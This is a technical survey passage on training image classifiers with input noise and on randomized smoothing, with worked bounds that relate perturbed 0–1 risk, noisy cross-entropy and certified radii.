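Training with small noise and training with the gradient penalty do not give exactly the same function, though Bishop concludes that they do. Dropping the second-derivative term moves the minimum, because the term's slope there is not negligible, even though its value is. Suppose the average target is $x^2$ and the inputs are spread evenly over a long interval. Away from the ends, the best function on noisy inputs is $x^2+\sigma^2$, while the gradient penalty gives $x^2+2\sigma^2$. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, describes the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" the standard ones. The gradient penalty is best treated as a guide to the kind of function that training with noise tends to produce.

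### Where the expansion breaks down

The expansion describes the network near the clean input, but for a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.5$ the noise vector is about as long as the image vector. The expansion would have to describe the network's output over that whole distance to be accurate.

Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, connect Gaussian noise with the heat kernel, the formula for how heat spreads. If we treat the loss at each input as a temperature, averaging it over the noise is equivalent to letting the heat spread for a time proportional to $\sigma^2$. The expansion assumes that the averaged loss keeps changing at its initial rate. Grandvalet and colleagues show that the expansion's accuracy depends on how smooth the network is everywhere, not just near the data.

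A loss that varies as $1+\cos(4x)$ shows how badly this can go. Its value at $x = 0$ is 2, and its exact average over the noise there is $1+e^{-8\sigma^2}$, compared with $2-8\sigma^2$ from the expansion:

| $\sigma$ | Exact noisy loss | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −6 |

The expansion is even less accurate for the 0–1 loss, which is constant away from the decision boundary. All its derivatives are zero there, so an expansion to any order predicts that noise has no effect. But if a linear classifier correctly labels an input at distance $\sigma$ from the boundary, it still mislabels 16% of the input's noisy copies.

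There is also theory for the opposite extreme, where the inputs are almost all noise. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) expand around pure noise instead of clean data. They analyse infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, whose predictions are weighted sums over the training examples. To leading order, the network assigns a test input to the class whose average clean image it resembles most. This holds for any depth and for many activation functions and kinds of noise.

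The kernel vote, which is the unrestricted minimiser of the perturbed 0–1 risk on a training set, has the same limit when the classes are equally large and all inputs have the same length. The weight of example $x_i$ at a point $z$ is then proportional to $\exp(z\cdot x_i/\sigma^2)$. For large $\sigma$ this is close to $1+z\cdot x_i/\sigma^2$, so a class's total weight depends only on the mean of its examples.

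Smoothing uses noise levels between the two extremes. Tahmassebpur and colleagues mix a share $1-p$ of the image with a share $p$ of noise, after scaling both to the same variance. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, so $\sigma = 0.5$ corresponds to $p$ of about 0.7. In their experiments, which mostly replaced random pixels instead of adding noise, the network's accuracy matched that of the class-mean rule near $p = 0.9$.

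### When the best classifier is the same

The two objectives agree most obviously when $\sigma$ is far smaller than the distances over which the labels change. The noise then hardly alters the label probabilities, so the best classifier on noisy inputs gives almost all clean inputs the same labels as the best classifier on clean inputs.

But even a very small $\sigma$ differs from $\sigma = 0$ when many planes separate two classes without error. These planes all have zero risk under ERM with the 0–1 loss. With noise, an example at distance 0.3 from the boundary adds 43 times as much to the risk as one at distance 0.4 when $\sigma = 0.1$, and 1.6 million times as much when $\sigma = 0.05$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the nearest examples dominate the risk, and the best plane is the one farthest from them. Chapelle and colleagues report a proof that the limit is the maximum-margin separator, which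 a support vector machine computes.

The two objectives agree at every noise level when the classes are symmetric. Suppose two classes are equally common, lie on opposite sides of a plane and are mirror images of each other across it. Any point $z$ on class A's side is closer to each A input than to that input's mirror image in B, so A has the larger total weight at $z$ for every $\sigma$, and the plane remains the best boundary. The points at $-1$ and $+1$ are the simplest example.

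The symmetry has to include the class frequencies. If 90% of the data sit at $-1$ with label A and 10% at $+1$ with label B, the best boundary on noisy inputs is at $1.1\sigma^2$. When $\sigma$ exceeds 0.95, this boundary is to the right of $+1$, so the best noise-trained classifier labels both clean points A, while ERM on the clean points still separates them.

The two objectives can also agree when noisy inputs from different classes barely overlap, so the label is still recoverable. Some classifier then has almost no error on noisy inputs and can also label the clean inputs correctly. It minimises the clean risk, so ERM can select it, but ERM can also select many others that fail under noise. For example, with points at $-1$ and $+1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a boundary at 0 and a boundary at 0.9 both have zero clean risk. On noisy inputs, the first almost never errs, while the second errs 8%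 of the time, so noise training rules out the second.

A wide enough gap between the classes makes labels recoverable from noisy inputs, and the gap can be shorter than the noise vector. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, study classifiers that depend on only $k$ directions of the input. If no shift of length up to $\gamma$ changes such a classifier's output, noise with $\sigma$ of order $\gamma/\sqrt{k\log(1/\epsilon)}$ adds at most $\epsilon$ to its error. Only the noise in those $k$ directions can change the label, and its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, compared with $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for the whole vector.

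### Three points on a line

The objectives differ even on three points, at $-1$, 0 and 1 with labels $+$, $-$, $+$. ERM can fit all three with one boundary anywhere between $-1$ and 0 and another anywhere between 0 and 1, but the kernel vote misclassifies the middle point once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.85.

Below that level, the vote gives the label $-$ to an interval around zero, which shrinks as $\sigma$ grows:

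| $\sigma$ | Interval with label $-$ | Noisy copies of 0 with the right label | Lowest perturbed 0–1 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.50 to 0.50 | 95% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | −0.50 to 0.50 | 68% | 21.1% |
| 0.8 | −0.27 to 0.27 | 27% | 32.8% |
| 1 | none | 0% | 33.3% |

A classifier that always predicts the outer points' label mislabels the middle point, so its perturbed risk is exactly one third at any noise level. At $\sigma = 1$, a classifier that kept its boundaries at $\pm 0.5$ would have a higher perturbed risk, 36.7%, because it would mislabel 62% of the noisy copies of the middle point and 24% of the copies of each outer point.

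As $\sigma$ increases, the smoothed classifier mislabels the middle point before the base classifier does. At $\sigma = 0.8$, the base classifier still labels the clean input 0 correctly, but it mislabels 73% of the noisy copies, so the majority vote is wrong. The share labelled correctly falls below one half at a $\sigma$ of about 0.66. Between 0.66 and 0.85, the base classifier minimises the perturbed risk and makes no errors on clean inputs, but smoothing it with the same $\sigma$ produces an error.

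### A threshold for any training set

Gao and colleagues prove that every set of three or more training inputs has such a threshold, above which the kernel vote can no longer reproduce every labelling of them (their Theorem 6). They assume that the original set of models can give the training inputs any combination of labels, citing experiments in which neural networks fitted random labels without error. They also assume that the noise is independent and symmetric in each dimension, with its peak at zero, which covers Gaussian noise.

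A point is hardest to keep when all the others have the opposite label. It survives if its own weight exceeds the sum of theirs, which for Gaussian noise means

$$1 > \sum_{j\neq i}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The right-hand side grows with $\sigma$, and the threshold is the noise level at which the inequality first fails for some point. A dataset of only two points has no threshold, because the weight of a single neighbour is always below 1.

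For the three points on the line, all eight labellings are possible up to $\sigma = 0.85$. Above that, the middle point can no longer have a different label from both outer points, which leaves six labellings. Above about 1.25, an outer point can no longer have a different label from the other two points either, so only the two labellings that give every point the same label remain.

Gao and colleagues use the standard split of a classifier's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best available classifier, and estimation error, which is the additional error from having to choose a classifier using limited data. Above the threshold there are fewer labellings to choose between, so estimation error can fall. If the true labelling is still available, approximation error stays at zero and training may need fewer examples. Otherwise, approximation error is positive and no amount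 of data removes it.

The saving in examples is likely to be modest. The bound that Gao and colleagues use requires $\log(|\mathcal H|/\delta)/\eta$ examples for an error of at most $\eta$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of available labellings. For 10% error with 95% probability, the bound requires 51 examples for eight labellings, 48 for six and 37 for two. If the true labelling is $+,-,+$ and the three points are equally likely, this saving comes with an error of at least one third.

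The theorem concerns the kernel vote, which Gao and colleagues use as a proxy for randomized smoothing. They chose it because the smoothed classifier depends on the base classifier's behaviour across the input space, while the vote depends only on the training data and the noise. A real network may not follow the vote, because its architecture and training restrict it in other ways. The theorem also counts labels at clean training inputs, and these can be right while the smoothed classifier is wrong, as the three points show.

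### Do photographs reach the threshold?

If two images are 10 apart, the best boundary between them is the plane halfway, at distance 5 from each. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a noisy copy of either image crosses that plane with probability $\Phi(-10)$, or about one in $10^{23}$.

Having more images makes little difference to this. If all the other 49,999 CIFAR-10 training images were at a distance of exactly 10 from a given image and had a different label, their combined weight at that image would exceed its own only above $\sigma = 2.15$. Typical smoothing levels run from 0.25 to 1. Real distances are mostly larger than 10, and the channel statistics that Cohen and colleagues list imply about 16 for two images picked at random.

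Near-duplicates are an exception. Three almost identical photographs could bring the theorem's threshold close to zero, because the theorem covers every possible labelling, including those that give one of the three a different label from the other two. The low threshold does no harm if all three show the same object and have the same label. A classifier's accuracy depends on the noise level at which the true labelling is lost, which can be far above the threshold.

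So at the usual noise levels, overlap between the clouds around different training images is unlikely to be what makes noisy training hard. It could still matter for the full distribution of photographs, which may contain images of different classes that are much closer together than any in the training set.

### Limited capacity, optimisation or generalisation

Suppose some classifier has almost no noisy loss on the training set. If a network's noisy training loss stays high, either the network cannot represent such a classifier or training fails to find one. If the noisy training loss is low but the loss on noisy copies of new images is high, the cause is poor generalisation, apart from any loss due to overlap between the noisy classes in the full distribution. There are recent theoretical results on each of these three problems, mostly for models much simpler than the networks used in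 practice.

*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) analyses the capacity of a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer. Without noise, the network needs about one feature per training example to fit the training set exactly. With $\ell$ noisy copies of each example, it needs about $\ell$ features per example. If that carried over to 50,000 images with 100 noisy copies each, an exact fit would take 5 million features. The result assumes Gaussian inputs and rests on a conjecture, which Dhifallah and Lu checked in simulations. It also concerns an exact fit of every copy, and they found that noise improved performance on new data well before that point.

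Worst-case theory gives a much smaller parameter count, but for much smaller perturbations. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) constructs networks that fit $N$ points and keep the right label throughout a small ball around each. About $\sqrt{N}$ parameters suffice, up to logarithmic factors, if the radius parameter is at most $1/(5N\sqrt{d})$. For CIFAR-10 that limit is about $7\times10^{-8}$, which is too small for the result to apply to smoothing.

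The theory of learning linear classifiers suggests that noise can make optimisation easier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues study how hard it is to find a classifier whose clean error is at most $\epsilon$ above the lowest perturbed 0–1 risk in a given set of classifiers. Matching the lowest clean risk can require finding a pattern so fine that the search is computationally intractable. Noise erases such patterns, so the learner has a weaker standard to meet.

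*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2026) shows how the computational complexity of learning falls as $\sigma$ grows. The result covers algorithms that work from approximate averages over the data, which include many common methods. With Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions and $\sigma$ at least $\epsilon$, such an algorithm must have complexity of about $d^{1/\sigma^2+\log(1/\epsilon)}$, up to constants in the exponent. Without noise, the exponent is $1/\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the exponent is 10,000 without noise and about 9 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The result does not describe noise training, because the learner sees clean examples and only its benchmark is noisy, but it does show that a noisy objective need not be computationally harder than a clean one.

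*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) examines how noise changes the gradient in two-layer neural networks. Noise of variance $\tau^2$ adds $\tau^2$ to the variance of the data in every direction, which changes which directions dominate the gradient. In one experiment with $\tau^2 = 0.25$, a previously suppressed component reappeared and another weakened relative to it. Noise can therefore change what a network learns first as well as what it would eventually learn.

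The results on generalisation are more favourable to noise. In the fixed-feature setting, Morisset and colleagues find that randomly altering the training inputs can greatly reduce the trained model's variance, or how much it depends on the particular training sample. They also find that this does not always bring the usual increase in bias, the systematic part of the error, when the features cannot represent the true function exactly, as is normal in practice.

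Training with input noise can improve accuracy on clean inputs, but only up to a limit. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) multiplies CIFAR-10 inputs by random factors with mean 1 and standard deviation $\kappa$ during training. For a network with one hidden layer, accuracy on clean test images improved at $\kappa$ of about 0.2. Above that level, it fell steadily for both this network and a convolutional one.

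Tahmassebpur and colleagues show how a network can generalise even when single training images are unrecognisable. With 80% of the pixels replaced by noise, networks with three hidden layers still classified about 70% or more of clean test images correctly on three datasets of small greyscale images with ten classes each. In their large-noise formula, the part of the output that separates the classes grows in proportion to the number of training examples per class, and the random background only with its square root. The ratio between the two is proportional to

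$$(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{N d}{C}},$$

for $N$ examples in $C$ classes. Four times as many examples therefore compensate for half the signal. They also trained and tested handwritten-digit classifiers at different corruption levels. For corrupted test images, the best training level was close to the test level, and ERM on clean images did worse. For clean test images, clean training was best.

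## What does a low perturbed risk guarantee about the smoothed classifier?

If training has worked, the base classifier mislabels only a small share of noisy copies of new inputs. This share is the perturbed 0–1 risk, which is the mean of $1-q$ over the data and is written $R_{01}$ to distinguish it from the certified radius $R$. The smoothed classifier $g$ depends on the value of $q$ at each input, but a low $R_{01}$ limits how many inputs can have a low $q$.

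### Twice the risk

If $g$ gives the wrong label, some other label has at least as many votes as the right one, so $q$ is at most one half. The input's term in the mean, $1 - q$, is then at least one half. Since no term is negative, $g$ misclassifies at most a fraction $2R_{01}$ of inputs. With $R_{01} = 10\%$, $g$ classifies at least 80% of inputs correctly. In the worst case, $q$ is just below one half on 20% of inputs and 1 on the rest.

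The same argument covers certified radii. The simple certificate gives a correct answer a radius of at least $r$ if $q \ge \Phi(r/\sigma)$. An input that falls short has $1-q > 1-\Phi(r/\sigma)$, so

$$\text{share of inputs not certified at } r \;\le\; \frac{R_{01}}{1-\Phi(r/\sigma)}.$$

(Both bounds are cases of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean.) For $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound guarantees these certified accuracies, assuming that $q$ is known exactly:

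| $R_{01}$ | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.25$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.75$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 3% | – | – | – |
| 10% | 80% | 68% | 37% | – | – |
| 5% | 90% | 84% | 68% | 25% | – |
| 1% | 98% | 97% | 94% | 85% | 56% |

A dash means that the risk gives no guarantee. At $R_{01} = 10\%$, the guarantee ends at $r = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 0.64$, the radius every input would have if $q$ were 0.9 everywhere. A guarantee at $r = 1$ requires a risk below 2.3%.

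No better bound follows from $R_{01}$ alone, because certified accuracy is exactly 37% when 63% of inputs have $q$ just under 0.84 and the rest have $q = 1$. That smoothed classifier still makes no errors, so a distribution of $q$ that gives the worst certified accuracy at one radius may not reduce it at another.

Since the mean of $q$ is $1-R_{01}$, certified accuracy at $r$ also has an upper limit of $(1-R_{01})/\Phi(r/\sigma)$. With a risk of 10% and $\sigma = 0.5$, certified accuracy at $r = 1$ could be anything from 0 to 92%.

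Estimating the perturbed 0–1 risk takes little compute, because one noisy copy of each test input is enough. If the base classifier mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 such copies, the risk is below 10.5% with about 95% confidence, and the error of $g$ is then below 21%. Certifying the same inputs with 100,000 copies each would take a billion runs of the network. But the estimate only bounds the fraction of inputs that $g$ gets wrong, and does not identify the inputs on which $g$ is right.

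If the risk is known to be low only on the training set, one must also show that it is low on new data. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proves a standard generalization bound for a family of two-label problems that includes Gaussian smoothing. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed to estimate the risk within $\eta$ grows like the VC dimension divided by $\eta^2$. (The VC dimension measures how rich a set of classifiers is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way.) The bound also requires enough noisy copies of each example. For a large network, it is more practical to estimate the risk on a fresh test set.

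### How loose the bounds are on real images

Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at $\sigma = 0.5$ imply that $R_{01}$ is roughly between 23% and 46%. Certified accuracy at $r$ is the share of inputs with $q$ above $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, so the figures at successive radii show how $q$ is distributed above one half. They fall from 66% at $r = 0$ to 43% at 0.5 and 8% at 1.5. For the 34% of inputs not certified at $r = 0$, we know only that $q$ is between 0 and about one half.

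Even at the low end of that range, the factor-two bound allows $g$ an error of 47%, while the measured error is 34%, counting abstentions as errors. At $r = 0.5$, the radius bound guarantees nothing, although the classifier has a certified accuracy of 43%. So the risk at this noise level is too high for the bounds to be very useful. They could still explain why reducing the risk to near zero would be sufficient.

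Ahmadi and colleagues bound the error of a single noisy copy after an attacker has moved the input by up to $\delta$. Their bound is the perturbed risk plus the total variation distance between the noise distributions before and after the move, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For Gaussian noise, this distance is $2\Phi(\delta/2\sigma)-1$, or 0.38 at $\delta = \sigma$, so a risk of 10% could rise to 48%.

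The flat-boundary argument gives a tighter limit by capping the attacked error at each input at $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-q)+\delta/\sigma)$. This cap is concave in $1-q$, so the average attacked error is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(R_{01})+\delta/\sigma)$, or 39% in the same example. Doubling that to cover the majority vote guarantees that at least 22% of inputs are safe from attack, compared with 37% when going directly from the risk to the certified radius.

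### One voter and the majority

The factor of two is well known in PAC-Bayes theory, the branch of learning theory that bounds the error of randomly chosen classifiers. A Gibbs classifier draws one voter at random for each input and returns its label, while the majority vote returns the label with the most votes among all voters. In randomized smoothing, every noise vector $\varepsilon$ defines a voter that labels $x$ as $f(x+\varepsilon)$. The Gibbs classifier labels a single noisy copy of $x$, so its error is $R_{01}$. With two labels, the majority vote is $g$. The main difference is that PAC-Bayes methods usually learn the distribution over voters, whereas smoothing fixes that distribution and learns $f$.

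Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, trace the bound to work by Langford and Shawe-Taylor in 2002 and show that it follows from Markov's inequality. The bound is still in use. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) presents it as classical and notes that most PAC-Bayes analyses control the vote's error only indirectly, through quantities like the Gibbs risk.

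The smoothed classifier $g$ takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and this vote can be wrong more often than a single noisy copy. In the three-point example at $\sigma = 0.8$, a single noisy copy gets the wrong label 32.8% of the time, while $g$ is wrong on one point in three (33.3%). Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues remark in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote* that such cases are rare in practice and that the vote often does much better than its average voter.

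They get a sharper bound by using the variance of $q$ over the data, $V$, as well as the mean. If $R_{01}$ is below one half,

$$\text{error of } g \;\le\; \frac{V}{V+\left(\tfrac12-R_{01}\right)^2}.$$

This bound comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how often a variable with known variance can be far above its mean. The smoothed classifier $g$ errs only when $1-q$ is at least $\tfrac12-R_{01}$ above its mean, which is rare when the variance is small. At $R_{01} = 10\%$, a standard deviation of 0.1 in $q$ limits the error rate of $g$ to 6%. A standard deviation of 0.2 gives 20%, the same as the factor-two bound, and the largest possible value, 0.3, gives a worse limit of 36%. Germain and colleagues prove that whenever this bound is below $2R_{01}$, it is the best that can be derived from the mean and variance alone.

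Two noisy copies per input are enough to estimate the variance, because the chance that both copies get a wrong label is the mean of $(1-q)^2$, which equals $V+R_{01}^2$. Suppose 10% of single copies get a wrong label. If both copies are wrong for 2% of inputs, then $V = 0.01$ and $g$ errs on at most 6% of inputs. If both are wrong for 5% of inputs, the bound is 20%, the same as the factor of two gives without the variance.

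The inequality also applies to radii. As long as $R_{01}$ is below $1-\Phi(r/\sigma)$, the share of inputs not certified at $r$ is at most

$$\frac{V}{V+\left(1-\Phi(r/\sigma)-R_{01}\right)^2}.$$

With a risk of 10%, $\sigma = r = 0.5$ and $V = 0.001$, at least 77% of inputs have a radius of at least $r$, compared with 37% using the risk alone. If $V$ is 0.01, the guarantee falls to 26%, so the bound that uses only the risk is better.

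When the risk is close to one half, the variance bound is very sensitive to the variance of $q$. At $R_{01} = 49\%$, the bound is zero if $q$ is constant but 50% if $q$ has a standard deviation of just 0.01. Lacasse and colleagues had this problem with boosting, which combines weak classifiers into a vote. Any slack in the variance estimate had a multiplied effect on the bound.

They also tested how well these quantities track the vote's error in practice, using the boosting algorithm AdaBoost on eleven two-label datasets, with voters that each look at a single feature. Neither the Gibbs risk nor the variance had a clear correlation with the vote's error, but the bound that combines them had an almost linear relation with it. This result is only suggestive for smoothing, because voters of that kind differ from each other far more than noisy copies passed through one network do.

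Using more noisy copies of each input tightens the bound further. If $g$ is wrong on an input, the right label wins a majority among an odd number $N$ of copies at most half the time, so the error of $g$ is at most twice the probability that the right label fails to win a majority. If $q$ is 0.9 everywhere, this gives a bound of 20% for one copy, 5.6% for three and 0.06% for eleven. Certification uses 100,000 copies to estimate $q$ for each input separately.

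A vote over finitely many copies also needs some margin. Ahmadi and colleagues use the same Markov argument to show that the share of inputs on which a noisy copy errs with probability at least $\tfrac12-\eta$ is at most $2R_{01}/(1-2\eta)$. With a risk of 10% and a margin of $\eta = 0.1$, at least 75% of inputs have $q$ above 0.6. The margin lets them replace fresh random draws with a list fixed in advance, whose length grows with $1/\eta^2$ and with the logarithm of the number of moves available to the attacker.

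### A high risk with a perfect vote

The converse of the factor-two bound does not hold, since $g$ can have low error when the perturbed risk is high. Suppose $q = 0.51$ on every input. Then $R_{01}$ is 49%, barely better than guessing between two labels, but $g$ makes no errors. The bound only limits its error to 98%. The gap can be wider with ten labels. If the right label gets 11% of the votes and each of the others gets about 9.9%, $g$ is perfect at a risk of 89%.

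However, such a vote has almost no certified robustness. At $q = 0.51$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is 0.013. If every input has a radius of at least $r$ under the simple certificate, then $q$ is at least $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ everywhere and the risk is at most $1-\Phi(r/\sigma)$. This bound is 16% for $r = \sigma$ and 2.3% for $r = 2\sigma$. A smoothed classifier can therefore be accurate without a low perturbed risk, but it needs one to have large certified radii on most inputs.

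### Equal risks, different smoothed classifiers

Now compare two base classifiers with the same risk of 10%. The first has $q = 0.9$ on every input. The second has $q$ very close to 1 on 90% of inputs and very close to 0 on the rest. At $\sigma = 0.5$, their smoothed versions differ in almost every respect:

| | $q = 0.9$ everywhere | $q$ near 1 on 90%, near 0 on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed 0–1 risk | 10% | 10% |
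| Error of $g$ | 0 | 10% |
| Certified accuracy at $r = 0.5$ | 100% | 90% |
| Certified accuracy at $r = 1$ | 0 | 90% |
| ACR | 0.64 | up to 1.7 |

The last figure uses the limit of $3.8\sigma$ that sampling places on any one radius. The first classifier is better up to a radius of 0.64, and the second is better beyond that. The choice between them depends on the size of attack that matters, and the perturbed risk has no term for that. The second classifier has a much higher ACR despite its errors, which is one reason to distrust ACR as a single score.

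A classifier can even have a higher risk than another and still have higher certified accuracy at every radius once smoothed. Suppose there are two labels, and one classifier has $q = 1$ on 80% of inputs and 0.49 on the other 20%, while another has $q = 1$ on 85% and 0 on 15%. The first has a risk of 10.2% and the second has 15%. But $g$ is wrong on 20% of inputs for the first and only 15% for the second, which also has higher certified accuracy at every radius. The first classifier has the lower risk because nearly half the votes are correct on the 20% of inputs where $q = 0.49$, but $g$ still misclassifies those inputs.

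The underlying problem is that $R_{01}$ weights every vote equally. Raising $q$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the risk as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, but only the second change increases the radius. Raising $q$ from 0.99 to 0.999 hardly changes the risk but, at $\sigma = 0.5$, adds 0.38 to the radius.

### From cross-entropy to the vote

Training lowers the noisy cross-entropy, $L$, and a low $L$ does imply a low $R_{01}$. When $f$ mislabels a copy, some other label has a score at least as high as the correct one, so the correct label's probability $F_y$ is at most one half. The loss on that copy is then at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Averaging over copies and inputs gives

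$$R_{01} \le \frac{L}{\log 2}, \qquad \text{error of } g \le \frac{2L}{\log 2} \approx 2.9\,L.$$

A noisy cross-entropy of 0.1 keeps the perturbed 0–1 risk below 14.5% and the error of $g$ below 29%.

The soft smoothed classifier, which averages the scores instead of counting votes, does not need the factor of two. It can be wrong only where the averaged correct-class score $G_y$ is at most one half, and there the expected loss under noise is at least $\log 2$. Its error is therefore at most $L/\log 2$. Salman and colleagues prove that the certificate also holds for averaged scores, with radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(G_y)$. So at most a share $L/(-\log\Phi(r/\sigma))$ of inputs can have a certified radius below $r$. For $L = 0.1$ and $\sigma = r = 0.5$, this guarantees the radius $r$ for 42% of inputs. For the majority vote, the bound through $R_{01}$ guarantees it for only 9%.

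As with the 0–1 risk, a low cross-entropy under noise is sufficient but not necessary for the smoothed classifier to be accurate. If $f$ gives the correct label a score of 0.51 on every noisy copy, the cross-entropy is 0.67, close to the value for guessing between two labels, but every vote is correct and so is the smoothed classifier.

### The argument of Cohen and colleagues

Cohen and colleagues justify noise training by a different route, in an appendix to their paper. They start from the aim of maximising the sum of $\log q$ over the training examples and reach cross-entropy in two steps:

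$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i \log q_i &= \sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\varepsilon)=y_i\big] \\
&\approx \sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\, F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon) \\
&\ge \sum_i \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon \log F_{y_i}(x_i+\varepsilon).
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last line is the negative of the total noisy cross-entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy raises it.

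Choosing to minimize the average of $-\log q$ already strongly favors the classifier with $q = 0.9$ everywhere over the split classifier of equal risk, because the penalty grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. The average is 0.11 for the first classifier. For the split classifier, it is 0.92 if $q$ is 0.0001 on the bad inputs, and it keeps rising as that value shrinks. Someone who wanted certified accuracy at $r = 1$ would choose the split classifier.

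The step marked "≈" replaces the vote with softmax probabilities. Softmax turns the network's raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Cohen and colleagues call it a smooth approximation to picking the top label, but it is accurate only when the network is confident. With two labels, lowering the correct-class probability from 0.51 to 0.49 on every copy changes the vote from unanimously correct to unanimously wrong, but lowers the average probability by only 0.02.

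Multiplying the raw scores by a constant $\beta$ before the softmax doesn't change the predicted labels, so $q$ stays the same. As $\beta$ grows, the probabilities approach 0 or 1, which brings each softmax output closer to a vote for a single class. Salman and colleagues point this out for attacks on the smoothed classifier, and expect a larger $\beta$ to make the approximation better but the optimisation harder.

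For training, there is another cost. Take one input with two labels and $q = 0.9$, where the correct label initially has probability 0.6 on the copies that $f$ gets right and 0.4 on the others:

| $\beta$ | Loss on noisy inputs | Loss of the averaged scores | $-\log q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 5.4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 2.03 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

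As $\beta$ grows, the loss of the averaged scores approaches $-\log q$, as it should. The loss on noisy inputs falls at first and then grows without limit, because the network becomes confidently wrong on the noisy copies it misclassifies. This loss is lowest at $\beta = 5.4$, where the network's confidence of 0.9 matches how often it is right. So a better softmax approximation makes the second step of the argument looser.

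### The Jensen gap

The second step, marked "≥", holds by Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Consider an input whose correct label scores 0.99 on half its noisy copies and 0.3 on the other half. The losses on the copies are 0.01 and 1.20, so their average is 0.61. The averaged score is 0.645, and its loss is 0.44, which is 0.17 lower than the average loss.

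Noisy cross-entropy is thus an upper bound on the loss of the averaged scores. Mohapatra and colleagues may have called it a lower bound because Cohen and colleagues work with log-probabilities, for which the inequality is reversed. The difference matters because reducing noisy cross-entropy limits the loss of the averaged scores only if it is an upper bound.

Noisy cross-entropy is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged scores, so if it is low, that loss is low too. But the model that minimises the bound need not minimise the loss, so Cohen and colleagues go too far when they write that minimising noisy cross-entropy will maximise the second line of their argument.

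The average loss over noisy copies equals the loss of the averaged scores only when the correct-class score is the same on practically every copy. For small variations, the gap between the two losses is about the variance of the score divided by twice its squared mean. Noisy cross-entropy therefore favours correct-class scores that are high on average and change little under noise. It is especially sensitive to rare, confident mistakes. If the correct label scores 1 on 99% of copies and $10^{-6}$ on the rest, the average loss over noisy copies is 0.14, practically all of it from that 1%. The loss of the averaged scores is 0.01, and $g$ has a certified radius of $2.3\sigma$ at this input.

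### Certificates that use more than the vote share

The ordinary certificate allows for the worst base classifier with a given vote share. More information about $f$ can give a larger radius.

Salman and colleagues' proof of the certificate shows where extra information could enter. The proof applies $\Phi^{-1}$ to the averaged score of the top label. The transformed score is zero when the averaged score is one half, and it is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $1/\sigma$ for each unit that the input moves. If it starts at $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the input must therefore move at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ before it reaches zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, stresses that the constant depends only on the noise level and holds for practically any base model.

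Only a classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary reaches the limit of $1/\sigma$. If a particular smoothed score changes more slowly, its true radius is larger than the certified one. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses this by deriving the best certificate possible from the vote share and the gradient of the smoothed score at $x$. In Cohen and colleagues' example with one label on an interval around zero, the gradient at zero is zero by symmetry, but a certificate based on the vote share alone must allow for the steepest possible fall there.

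Another approach limits the base classifier itself. If its scores are $K$-Lipschitz, they cannot jump, and the steepest possible change is a ramp of width $1/K$. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* explains that this makes the smoothed score change more slowly and so enlarges the certified radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* works out the improvement in general. Where the averaged score is one half, its formula limits the slope of the transformed score to

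$$\frac{K}{\phi(0)}\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2K\sigma}\right)-1\right],$$

where $\phi(0) \approx 0.40$ is the height of the standard normal curve at zero. For $K = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.12$, this is 7.0 instead of the usual 8.3, which is a useful gain. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it is 1.98 instead of 2, because the noise is already much wider than the ramp. The gain also vanishes as the averaged score approaches 1. These certificates apply to averaged scores, since the labels that $f$ gives do jump at its decision boundary.

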